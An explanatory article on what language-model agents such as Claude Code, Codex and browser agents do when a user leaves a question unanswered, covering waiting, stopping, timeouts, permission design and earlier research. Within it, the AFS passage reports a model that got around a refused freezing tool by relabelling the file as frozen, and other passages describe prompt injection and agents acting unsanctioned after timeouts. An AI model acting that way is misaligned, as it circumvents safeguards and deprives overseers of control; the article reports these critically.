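# Language-model agents running unattended when users do not respond

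## What happens when an agent asks and nobody answers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It edits files, runs commands or clicks through web pages, then uses the results to choose its next step. The best-known examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software. People now give agents jobs that last for hours and leave them running unattended. Partway through, an agent sometimes needs something from the user, such as a decision about a requirement or permission to run a risky command. If it asks and the user doesn't reply, the agent or the software around it has to wait, stop, guess or find another way to continue.

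### The loop, and where a question fits in it

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it that runs the tools, displays the model's questions on a screen, and passes the results back to the model. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as a harness that adds tools and hidden prompts to a language model. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own product, where Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

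Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle OpenAI built. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and some standing instructions, including when to ask the user for permission to run a command. An agent's readiness to ask therefore depends partly on text supplied by its makers. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. When the model produces a message with no tool request, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

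An agent can ask something at two points in this cycle. One is at the end of its turn, when its final message can be a question. Bolin lists this among the normal endings. The loop then stops, as it would after a finished job, and nothing happens until the user types.

The other way for an agent to ask is to call a tool made only for asking questions, such as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and the application that displays them can add a free-text box. The loop pauses instead of ending while the call is open, and Anthropic tells developers that the call can stay open indefinitely. If the user may take longer to reply than the program can sensibly keep running, the harness can save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives.

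When an agent asks the user questions, the application returns a text record that pairs each question with the label of the chosen option or with whatever the user typed. The harness passes this record to the model as a tool result. The model cannot observe the user in any other way, so the harness can send a synthetic reply of its own as the tool result when nobody has answered.

While a question of this sort is open, the model is not running. It receives no text and produces none, so it cannot decide to stop waiting and do something else. The model can choose whether to ask and what to do before asking, but once it has asked, only the harness can end the wait. Some agents cannot ask at all. Anthropic's question tool, for example, is unavailable to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job.

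### Three requests that look alike on screen

An agent might have the job of splitting one overgrown table in a customer database into several smaller ones. It could send its user three quite different requests, each of which would appear as a short text with a few options under it.

An agent might ask whether an old column must be kept. This is a clarifying question, a request for information about what the user wants. In principle, that information could also be in a design document or a colleague's memory.

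The agent might ask to run the command that deletes the column. This is a permission prompt, which asks for what is essentially a yes or no to one specific action before the harness carries it out. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) shows an example from OpenAI's Codex, a request to run a project's tests. The turn pauses until the user agrees, agrees and skips the prompt for similar commands in future, or refuses. Claude Code also lets an application give users the option to edit the command before approving it, or to refuse and suggest something else.

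The agent might instead present the whole restructuring as a list of steps and ask whether to begin, which is called plan approval. Claude Code has a mode for this. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that in this mode the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Clarifying questions are especially common then, so a user may receive both a question and a plan to approve within a few minutes.

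In Claude Code, clarifying questions and permission prompts reach the application through the same function, and the developer has to check the tool's name to tell them apart. This is easy to get wrong, and it matters when no user is there to respond. Anthropic's sample code for permission prompts treats any input other than "y" as a refusal, which is a sensible default for a command that deletes files. A question like "which of these two layouts do you want?" has no comparable default, because "no" does not answer it.

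What the agent lacks when nobody answers also depends on what it asked. If it asked a clarifying question, it lacks a fact, which it might find with a good enough search. An unanswered permission prompt leaves it without authority, which it can't get by searching the code. If it proposed a plan, it may lack both. Information and permission can be hard to tell apart in practice. A user who replies "no, we don't need that column" has given information, but may or may not have meant for the agent to delete it.

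Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives rough figures for how often each need arises. Researchers sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and had Claude classify why it had stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. The count probably excludes permission prompts that the harness raises in the middle of a turn. Even so, many of the questions an absent user leaves unanswered are likely to be about preferences, and treating silence as a refusal doesn't tell the agent which approach to take.

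### Attended, unattended and headless runs

In an attended run, somebody is watching and can reply within a minute or so. In an unattended run, nobody is watching or ready to reply, though a screen may well show the question. A headless run starts from a script or a schedule and has no such screen. OpenAI offers a headless command-line mode for Codex, which Chen recommends for automated jobs that should finish without interaction and clearly signal success or failure when they exit.

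A run can become unattended without the harness detecting any change, such as when the user closes the laptop or falls asleep. Codex's web version keeps its state on a server, so work continues after the browser tab is closed. Claude Code can send a message by Slack, email or phone when it is waiting for approval, which helps if the user is awake and willing to look.

A user may also be present but have too many agents to watch. Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, describes using Herdr, a tool that displays many agent sessions together, to find the one blocked on a question. Hall adds that the tool does not help determine whether the agent should still be working on that question.

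*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a headless run in ordinary use. Five times a day, a small computer with no monitor starts a Claude Code session that works through eight software projects. The session sorts reported problems, repairs failing automated tests and builds features that Holloran requested the night before. It submits the results as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can inspect before merging them. Holloran judges the work at the end of each run, and nobody is there to answer questions during it.

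Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one 14.6-hour night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of a phone app, one after another. Each agent first wrote a plan, which another Claude Code session, acting as manager, approved in place of Blahunka. The model was at work for only 26% of the night. Blahunka's categories for the rest include test suites, builds and checks in a phone simulator, as well as idle time. This section counts time as stalled only when an agent is waiting for a person, not when it is waiting for a slow test.

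It is hard to say how long agents can work alone. The most quoted figure is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, Anthropic quotes METR's estimate as nearly five hours. Newer models are harder to measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models in AI research work were also getting harder to measure.

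METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At, say, four times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in four. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so an agent has little reason to ask questions. METR acknowledges that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. A long horizon therefore shows that a model can keep working when its instructions are complete, but doesn't show what happens when they are incomplete.

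Anthropic measured much shorter running times in practice. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the extreme tail was long, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures are nearly a year old and cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude scheduled fleets like Holloran's. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If that pattern holds for overnight work, agents are most likely to ask questions during the jobs that people most want to leave running.

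### The possible outcomes

Suppose the database agent runs into a problem at 11:20 pm, with a night's work left to do. The new layout has no place for one old column. Nothing in the project's code reads that column, but the agent can't see every program that connects to the database, so it asks whether the column must be kept. The user has gone to bed and returns at 7:20 am. What the user finds then depends on how the agent and its harness handled eight hours without a reply.

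| What happened after 11:20 pm | What the user finds at 7:20 am |
|---|---|
| The agent waited | The question, still on the screen, and no progress since |
| It stopped and reported | A closed run, with a note of what is done and what blocked the rest |
| It guessed | A finished restructuring, with the column either kept or deleted |
| It took only reversible actions | New tables on a separate copy, and the live database as it was |
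| It worked on with the question pending | The parts that do not depend on the column, finished, and the question still open |
| It got the decision elsewhere | A restructuring that follows a written rule, a colleague's answer or the verdict of a second model |

Waiting and stopping look much the same to a user who returns in the morning, because the question about the column is still unanswered. But a waiting agent keeps its place in the loop and can continue as soon as an answer arrives, while a stopped agent has returned the job to the user. Real harnesses also mix the outcomes. One might wait for a set period, called a timeout, and then let the agent guess. Another might have the agent build everything it can on a copy and then stop.

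An agent's changes to a database are harder to undo than most coding work. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments. If the agent deletes a column from a live customer database, recovery depends on whether someone made a backup, and how recently.

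Two things can go wrong. The first is stalled work, where the task makes no progress because the agent is waiting for a person. In the example, the agent waits eight hours for an answer the user could have given in ten seconds. The length of the stall depends on when the user went to bed, not on how hard the question was.

The second is unsanctioned action, meaning action the user did not ask for or approve. The harm from a wrong guess depends on which way it goes. If the agent keeps a column that nobody wanted, the user gets a cluttered table and perhaps a morning of rework. If it deletes one that the billing department still reads every month, the data may be lost. Even a harmless deletion can be unsanctioned, because the agent asked the user to decide and then decided alone.

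## The case for waiting or stopping

Under the strictest policy, the agent may not take any step that depends on the user's answer until the user replies. In the database example, the old column stays in place until somebody decides, whether that takes ten seconds or eight hours.

The first reason to wait or stop is that the agent asked because it lacked the user's judgment, and it still lacks that judgment after eight hours of silence. If it was right to ask at 11:20 pm, it has no better grounds for deciding alone at 7:20 am.

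Users also come to rely on an agent's questions as checks. Someone who has watched an agent ask before every deletion may reasonably leave it working with access to a live database, and may not make a backup. If the agent then treats a few minutes of silence as permission, users lose this protection when they are away and need it most.

A safety check "fails open" if it lets everything through when it breaks. Anthropic guards against this in parts of Claude Code. When a background subagent in a headless run needs permission and no program answers on the user's behalf, the harness refuses the action. Developers can also write their own checks with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building applications on Claude Code. If one of these checks on a tool call runs past its time limit, the harness blocks the call. Anthropic treats similar checks on incoming messages the same way, because they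 may be enforcing a policy and "must not fail open". But if a check written as an ordinary script times out on a message, the message goes through unless the developer has chosen otherwise.

The third reason is that a wrong guess can cost more than waiting. The user can still give a useful answer in the morning, but may be unable to restore a deleted column. Suppose that waiting until morning costs *D*, a wrong deletion costs *L*, and the agent would guess wrong with probability *p*. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. For example, if the lost night is worth $200 and the agent guesses wrong one time in twenty, waiting is cheaper when a wrong deletion would cost more than $4,000. *D* is usually limited to about a night's work, while *L* can be far larger if the billing department loses its records. When *L* is small, as it would be for the wrong shade of blue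 on a button, guessing is cheaper.

### Waiting and stopping

Waiting and stopping both leave the decision to the user. Waiting preserves everything the agent has read and worked out, which can be a lot after several hours. Stopping leaves only the partial work and a report, but it frees the machine and gives a definite result to whatever started the run. This matters for scheduled jobs, where another program may be waiting for the run to succeed or fail. After a stop, however, somebody has to start the work again, and the new agent has only the report and the files to go on. A useful report therefore covers what is finished, what has not been started, and which decision would let the work continue.

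*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a platform that runs scientific projects for tens of hours, with a person present for a few minutes every few hours. It saves its state at every turn and can resume after the machine restarts. The part of AFS that runs experiments may not substitute an easier experiment and report it as the original. If it can't do what the plan requires, it may investigate further, obtain what is missing, ask, or declare the task infeasible.

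The team also recorded cases where stopping went wrong. An earlier quality check in AFS killed runs, and 87% of them never recovered. In another case, a model tried to freeze a manuscript (lock it as final). When the freezing tool refused, the model saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen. The team conclude that an instruction in a prompt is the weakest way to enforce a rule, and that the harness should make the forbidden step impossible. They base this on their own projects and report no comparison with other systems. A blocking question partly does this, because the model isn't running while the question is open. A refusal is weaker, because the model runs again afterwards and can look for another way to do the same thing.

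Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft for public consultation in September 2026, includes a general duty to stop. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent without permission to delete a column could not empty it and leave the heading in place. The rule gives less guidance when the agent has permission but doesn't know what the user prefers, since choosing between two permitted layouts breaks no rule.

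Nobody can yet say how well models would follow the code, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training before publishing it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page document as a guide for model development in 2027 and beyond.

### How a harness makes waiting cheap

The simplest way to wait is to leave the program open all night with a question on the screen. The model costs nothing during that time, but the program has to keep running. If the laptop restarts at 3 am to install an update, the session may be lost. Anthropic also gives developers the option of saving the session and letting the program exit, which avoids that risk.

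The Agent SDK does this with a decision named "defer". It relies on a hook, a small piece of the developer's own code that the harness runs at a fixed point, in this case just before a tool call. The hook can allow the call, deny it, pass it to the user as a permission prompt, or defer it. If the database agent ran headless under an application that used "defer", Anthropic's procedure would go like this:

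1. At 11:20 pm Claude calls the AskUserQuestion tool to ask about the column, and the harness runs the hook.
2. The hook returns "defer". The tool does not run, the turn ends with a result marked "tool_deferred", and the unanswered call stays in the saved transcript. The Claude Code process can now exit.
3. The application that started the run reads the question from the result, shows it to the user in its own interface, and waits.
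4. The user answers at 7:20 am. The application starts Claude Code again with the identifier of the saved session, and the same tool call triggers the hook a second time.
5. The hook returns "allow" together with the user's answer. The tool runs, Claude receives the answer as its result, and the work continues.

In the last step, the hook has to return "allow" along with the original questions and an answer to each, so a bare approval can't replace a decision about the column.

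Anthropic sets no timeout on a deferred call and no limit on retries, so if the application resumes the session too early, the hook can defer again. However, Claude Code deletes old sessions from the disk after 30 days by default. A user who returns from a long leave could find that the question and the record of where the agent stopped are both gone.

The procedure also works only in headless runs, and only when Claude makes a single tool call in the turn. If Claude asks its question alongside other calls, the harness ignores "defer", logs a warning, and handles the question call through the normal permission process. The developer has to give the run a permission host, a component that can receive questions for the user. Without one, Claude Code does not offer the model the question tool, so the model may well guess instead.

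If the application sends a new message along with the resume command, Claude answers the message without the missing result and does not run the deferred call. An application that automatically sends "please continue" when the user returns could therefore skip the question it had saved overnight. The harness also does not restore most permission settings when a run resumes, so the developer has to set them again. If the tool Claude tried to call is no longer available, the run exits with an error that names the tool.

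A saved session preserves the conversation, but everything else can change while the agent waits. By morning a colleague may have added rows to the table or deleted the column by hand. An agent that resumes after eight hours should check the database again before acting on what it read the previous evening.

None of this shortens the wait unless the user learns that there is a question. With "defer", the developer's application has to notify the user itself. In an ordinary terminal session, Claude Code sends an alert for a permission prompt once the user has not typed for about six seconds, which it treats as having stepped away. Developers who want the alert immediately can attach a hook to the permission request.

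Claude Code does less to alert the user to a question in the agent's closing message. It sends an idle alert about a minute after the agent finishes responding, but the alert shows only that Claude is waiting for the next message. A user who glances at it could easily think the job is finished. Claude Code doesn't send the alert while a background agent is still running.

Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) introduced a phone push notification for when a long task finishes or Claude needs a decision to keep going. The user first has to connect Remote Control, then switch the alerts on or ask for one in the prompt. Anthropic also has an alert for when a background session starts waiting for input, but it fires only while the user has the agent view screen open, so it probably misses the users who most need to hear about a stalled agent.

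### Browser and desktop agents

Waiting is the usual rule for agents that work in a web browser, partly because they often have no choice. A coding agent can search a project for a missing fact, but a browser agent can't search for the user's password or the code that a bank has just sent to the user's phone. Browser agents also act on other people's systems, so the user can't reverse a sent email or a flight purchase by restoring an earlier version of a file.

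ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent keeps working after the user closes the conversation or turns off the phone, but pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. At login pages, the user types the password into a secure form that the model cannot see. OpenAI designed the agent to ask for confirmation before steps that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as paying or confirming a booking.

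By default, ChatGPT asks for permission to visit each new site, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports, and a user who relaxes this setting still has to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI is stricter about site tools, which are functions that a website offers to the agent in the ChatGPT desktop app. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the whole task. A user's silence certainly can't authorize a step that earlier approval of the task does not cover.

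OpenAI used to require users to be present while its earlier browser agents worked on certain sites. Its system card for o3 Operator, which describes that agent's risks, lists this "watch mode" as a requirement on high-risk sites such as email. The mode was meant to guard against the agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page to trick the agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes watch mode in the later ChatGPT agent as pausing the work whenever the user became inactive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar rule for the company's own web browser, where the agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching.

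The rule was a nuisance in practice. Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us* describes a reporter who asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of email. A banner warned that ChatGPT would work only while the reporter viewed the tab, which removed most of the benefit, since the reporter wanted to do other things in the meantime. Willison complained instead that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who watched the agent carefully at all times.

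OpenAI has since discontinued both products. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and that its browsing agent would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and refers users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser does not mention watch mode and describes nearly the opposite, an agent that keeps working after the user leaves.

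OpenAI has moved from requiring the user's presence to requiring the user's reply at particular steps. This makes unattended work possible but relies more on the agent. Watch mode stopped work on a sensitive site whether or not the agent had noticed anything wrong. A confirmation protects the user only if the agent recognises that a step needs one, and an agent fooled by a malicious page may not. Even among the older products, ChatGPT Agent in some cases moved on automatically when it asked for feedback and got none, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index.

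Anthropic relies more on outright refusal. Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, has three modes. In the first, Claude asks before each action. In the second, it reviews its own actions for safety and asks only when needed, and in the third it skips approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets some limits that hold in every mode:

| What Claude does in every mode | Actions |
|---|---|
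| Refuses | Purchases and other financial transactions; trades; creating accounts; permanent deletions, including emails and messages; handling sensitive card or ID data; downloading files from untrusted sources; modifying system files; following instructions found in emails or web pages |
| Asks for explicit permission | Changing permission settings; granting authorisations; entering potentially sensitive information into a website |

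Refusal has a practical advantage over confirmation in an unattended run because it doesn't require the user to respond. An agent that isn't allowed to buy anything can compare flights, report the best one and finish, but an agent that needs approval to buy has to wait for the user to return, and the fare may have changed by then.

The second mode can also gradually turn into waiting. When the safety review blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking for permission at each step. With nobody there to answer, the job would then stall at the next step, even if that step was harmless.

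### When a trivial question costs a night

Suppose the agent had asked at 11:20 pm whether to name the new tables in the singular or the plural. Under a strict policy, it would also wait eight hours for that answer. Most people would call this absurd, and such cases may be common, since a choice between approaches was the most frequent reason for stopping in Anthropic's sample of Claude Code turns. The policy could also reduce safety, because a user who has lost several nights this way may switch approvals off altogether, and the agent would then no longer ask about changes like the one to the billing column.

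Better notification is the easiest way to shorten the wait when an agent stops to ask a question. A user who is awake can answer a phone alert within a minute. Alerts help much less when the user is asleep, and few people want an agent to wake them over a minor question. People also start to ignore alerts when they get too many, so notification works best if the agent asks rarely.

The agent can also ask its questions at the start, while the user is still there. Mistral AI's agent, Work, often asks follow-up questions before starting a non-trivial task, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. With Claude Code's question tool, the agent could settle the table names and three other preferences in one short exchange. Users can also grant routine permissions in advance. Mistral recommends permanently approving frequently used read-only functions and requiring manual approval for deletions.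 Claude Code has a command that searches past sessions for common read-only actions and proposes a list to approve.

But an agent can ask early only about what it can foresee. The naming question was there from the start, but the question about the old column arose only after the agent had studied the database and found no place for it. A planning phase helps, though the user has to stay until the agent has finished exploring. On a large project, some questions will still come up after the user has left.

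An agent that stops for an answer can still leave useful work behind. OpenAI suggests asking the cloud browser to find an appointment at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office, and prepare a booking for approval, so that the user comes back to a form that needs one click. A database agent could leave the new layout written out, the tests ready, and a note that the column is the only open point. How much this saves depends on when the question comes up, because an agent has plenty to show after six hours but almost nothing after ten minutes.

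These remedies do not help when the user is asleep and the agent has a minor question that it could not have foreseen. Under a strict policy, the agent then loses a night of working time. Anthropic has accepted that loss in Claude Code, which for a period had a time limit on waiting but now waits indefinitely again.

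## The case for going ahead after a time limit

With a time limit, or timeout, the agent guesses only after the user has had some time to reply. Under a ten-minute limit, the database agent could choose between singular and plural table names at 11:30 pm and work through the night. The user might dislike the choice, but would wake up to a finished job.

### Why a guess can be better than a wait

The main argument is that a small question can hold up a lot of work, which even critics of time limits accept. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticised at length a time limit that Anthropic had added to Claude Code. But in an online discussion with Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who added it, Alders recalled leaving Claude to do a job meant to take hours and coming back to find that it had asked a question early on. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)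 for waiting for Claude Code*, assumes that every user who leaves Claude Code working alone has had this experience, and recommends a time limit for such jobs.

Capable models also tend to make acceptable choices. By the time a model asks a multiple-choice question, it has worked out the options and often prefers one of them. OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through Telegram, Discord or Slack, has a tool for asking the user questions. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the tool's instructions tell the model to list its recommended option first. If the user would have picked that option anyway, waiting for an answer only delays the work.

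Some evidence suggests that users mostly agree with what agents propose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This support is indirect, because approving a command is different from choosing between designs, and Anthropic adds that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Even 93% accuracy may be too low for a long run. An agent that guessed right 93% of the time and made ten independent guesses in a night would have about an even chance of getting at least one wrong.

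Defenders of time limits reply that the user can correct a wrong guess afterwards. One user in the discussion with Thariq thought agents should continue by default for this reason, and said that this made a fleet of them easier to manage. Another user, who writes difficult systems code, leaves an agent alone to try several approaches to a first draft and expects to rework the result by hand. Rejecting a finished draft can be easier than answering an abstract question about one that doesn't exist yet.

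A mistake is easy to correct only if the user can undo it and the agent has not built much on top of it. If the agent picks the wrong table names at 11:30 pm, it can rename them in the morning, but if it picks the wrong layout, the user may have to throw away everything it built on that layout overnight.

### The 60-second limit in Claude Code

Anthropic originally designed Claude Code's question tool to show a dialog that blocked the agent's loop until the user answered, as *Seeing like an agent* describes. Anthropic changed this in version 2.1.198 on 1 July 2026. If the user did not respond within 60 seconds, the harness closed the question and sent the model a message saying that the user might be away from the keyboard. The message ended, "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

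nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on Alders's analysis of the program's code, describes how this looked to users. For the first 40 seconds, the dialog looked like an ordinary question that would stay open. A countdown appeared only for the last 20. A user who looked away soon after the question appeared could easily miss it, especially with several agents running.

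The timer could also cut off a half-finished answer. If a user had answered two of four questions and was looking up the third when the minute ended, the harness submitted the two answers and the model guessed the others.

The timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals, so Claude still had to wait before running a command that needed approval. But nocode.tech notes that plenty of teams run Claude Code with permission prompts off, or approve commands such as deployment in advance. For those teams, a question like "staging or production?" could be the last chance for a person to intervene. The headline's claim that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" misdescribes the timer, but the effect could be much the same for these teams.

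Anthropic had not announced any of this. Its changelog for version 2.1.198 listed 30 changes, none about the timer. On 2 July, a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Anthropic then released version 2.1.199, and its changelog listed 24 more changes, again without mentioning the timer. At that point, users could turn the timer off only with an undocumented environment variable, which they learned about from a comment under Nogin's report. The report received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

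Many of the complaints came from people who had been at their desks. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a user who paused to think about which approach to take and found that Claude had already started on one. This happened three times in one day, and the user at first took it for a glitch. Another user, in the discussion with Thariq, looked up the answer in product documentation on a second monitor and turned back to find the question gone. The same user pointed out that Superpowers, a popular add-on for Claude Code, begins by asking many questions about what a product should do, which a user can hardly answer in a minute each.

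Thariq took responsibility for the change and apologised, saying that it "did not meet our bar". The timer was meant to help users who had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but Thariq agreed that the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog. The question tool was not meant as a safety gate, though Thariq now realised that some users treated it as one.

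The good internal feedback was probably a poor guide to how the public would react. As one user told Thariq, people outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs. A wrong guess does little harm to someone who runs many agents in isolated copies of a project, but it can do more to someone whose single agent is working on uncommitted files, which have no saved version to return to.

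Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, about two days after Nogin's report. Anthropic said in the release note that question dialogs would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout. Alders was not satisfied, because the code was still in the program and so was the process that had turned it on silently. The first objection seems weak, since an optional timer needs the code. The second is stronger, because a user who relies on an agent to wait has to know when that changes.

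### What the model receives when time runs out

Accounts of the timer differ on whether the harness or the model makes the choice. Tsukuboshi wrote that the harness adopts the pre-selected option when the time runs out. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* also says that Claude Code picks an answer for the user. nocode.tech instead describes a message instructing the model to proceed. If the harness submitted the pre-selected option, the model would treat it as the user's decision even though the user had decided nothing.

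According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, when the time runs out, the harness submits any options the user had already selected and tells Claude that the user may be away. Claude then proceeds on its own judgment and can ask again later. So if the user has selected nothing, Claude makes the choice rather than the harness, and it may well choose the option it had recommended.

Tsukuboshi is therefore right only about options that the user has selected. Even these can mislead the model. A user might select "delete the column", then have doubts and go to check with the billing department. If the timer runs out in the meantime, the model receives "delete the column" as the user's choice.

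Anthropic's *settings reference* lists the timer's options as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and "never", which is now the default. Users can set the timer for themselves and organisations can set it for their staff, but a project's own settings files cannot, so a user who downloads somebody else's project does not get a timer with it. The countdown still appears only for the last 20 seconds, but pressing any key restarts the timer, and in some terminals switching back to the window does too.

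The question tool also had an undocumented input field for the timeout, which applications built on Claude Code could fill in when they answered on the user's behalf. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reject such answers in headless runs and in applications built with the Agent SDK.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had added a permissions setting that also lets an agent continue without a user's response, but with the opposite default. With this setting on, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval and continues the turn. An unattended agent can therefore keep working in both cases, by guessing the answer to a question or by going without a permission.

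### Timers in Codex and other agents

OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes an experimental request that Codex can use to ask the user one to three short questions. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that the request has an optional field, autoResolutionMs, which sets the number of milliseconds after which the application displaying the question may close it without the user's input. Mercer is a pen name used by the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells connections between agents and other software.

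The Claude Code harness applied one limit to every question, but in Codex the model fills in the timer field as part of its tool call, so it can choose whether each question has a timer. In principle, it could set one minute for the question about table names and leave out the field for the one about the billing column. However, Mercer's guide is for users who found that Codex was answering its own planning questions after 60 seconds.

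Mercer suggests two ways to stop this. The user can write a standing instruction that tells Codex to leave the field out, though some users report that the model sometimes still includes it. A more reliable method is a hook that deletes the field before the question reaches the application. Mercer advises against turning off the question tool, because Codex may then guess without asking.

OpenAI offered no simple switch to turn off the timer as of 31 July 2026, when Mercer found a request for one still open. One user in the discussion with Thariq said that OpenAI was refusing to let people disable its 60-second limit, and that some customers had changed Codex's open-source code to do it themselves. Another remembered a similar feature appearing briefly in Codex's add-on for the VS Code editor. These last two accounts are users' comments, and OpenAI changes Codex often, so it may have added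 a switch since.

OpenClaw waits longer for a reply, 15 minutes by default, though the model can choose any limit from 30 seconds to an hour. If nobody replies, the tool returns the status "no_answer" and the agent continues with its best judgment. OpenClaw also tells the model to ask only about decisions that belong to the user, and never to ask whether it may proceed. The time limit seems inconsistent with this instruction, because it lets the agent make those same decisions when the user doesn't reply. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also had a timed skip, which its staff defended in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* as the best default for most users.

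### Older research on acting, asking and taking back control

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead.

Each choice has an expected value that depends on *p*. The expected value of going ahead is *p* times the value of wanted help, plus (1 − *p*) times the value of unwanted help, which is usually negative. Horvitz compared the expected values of the three choices and obtained two thresholds for *p*. The system should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. A more harmful mistake raises the upper threshold, so the system needs to be surer before it acts without asking.

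LookOut also had a timeout, but if the user ignored its offer of help, it withdrew the offer instead of going ahead. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help. Doing nothing was safe because the user could still enter the meeting by hand. A coding agent that does nothing leaves its job unfinished, so its designers are tempted to treat silence as a reason to continue.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) deals with slow replies from users. It describes Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that gave each researcher a software assistant. An assistant could reschedule meetings or volunteer its user to give a talk. In an early version, the assistant asked the user about uncertain decisions, waited for a fixed time and then acted alone.

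The fixed limit caused mistakes similar to those Claude Code users feared. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because Pynadath had not answered in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

The researchers concluded that an agent should plan what to do if the person is slow to reply. It could ask one person, then take the decision back after a certain time or pass it to somebody else. It could also give the person more time, for example by delaying a meeting for 15 minutes while its user was still on the way. Their method chose when to act based on how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely the person was to reply by a given time, and how much harm the delay would do.

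### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simplified version of that calculation, using invented numbers, illustrates when a time limit makes sense.

Suppose the agent has waited *t* minutes without a reply. Let *w* be the cost of waiting one more minute, and let *h*(*t*) be the chance per minute that the user replies at that point. Let *L* be the expected loss from guessing, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. If the user replies, the agent no longer has to guess and avoids that loss. Another minute of waiting therefore costs *w* and saves *h*(*t*) × *L* on average, so waiting pays as long as

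*h*(*t*) × *L* > *w*.

If *h* is constant, no finite time limit is best. A user who has been silent for ten minutes is then exactly as likely to reply in the next minute as at the start. So if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is, and the agent should wait until the answer comes; otherwise, it should have guessed immediately. As long as each minute of delay does the same harm, a time limit is best only when a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues. A deadline can also justify a time limit, because the harm from each minute of delay then rises, as it did for the meetings in Electric Elves.

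Silence often does make a reply less likely, because it is evidence that the user has left. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user is present and would reply after 2 minutes on average. Otherwise the user is away and returns after 480 minutes on average. If replies arrive at a steady rate in each case, then

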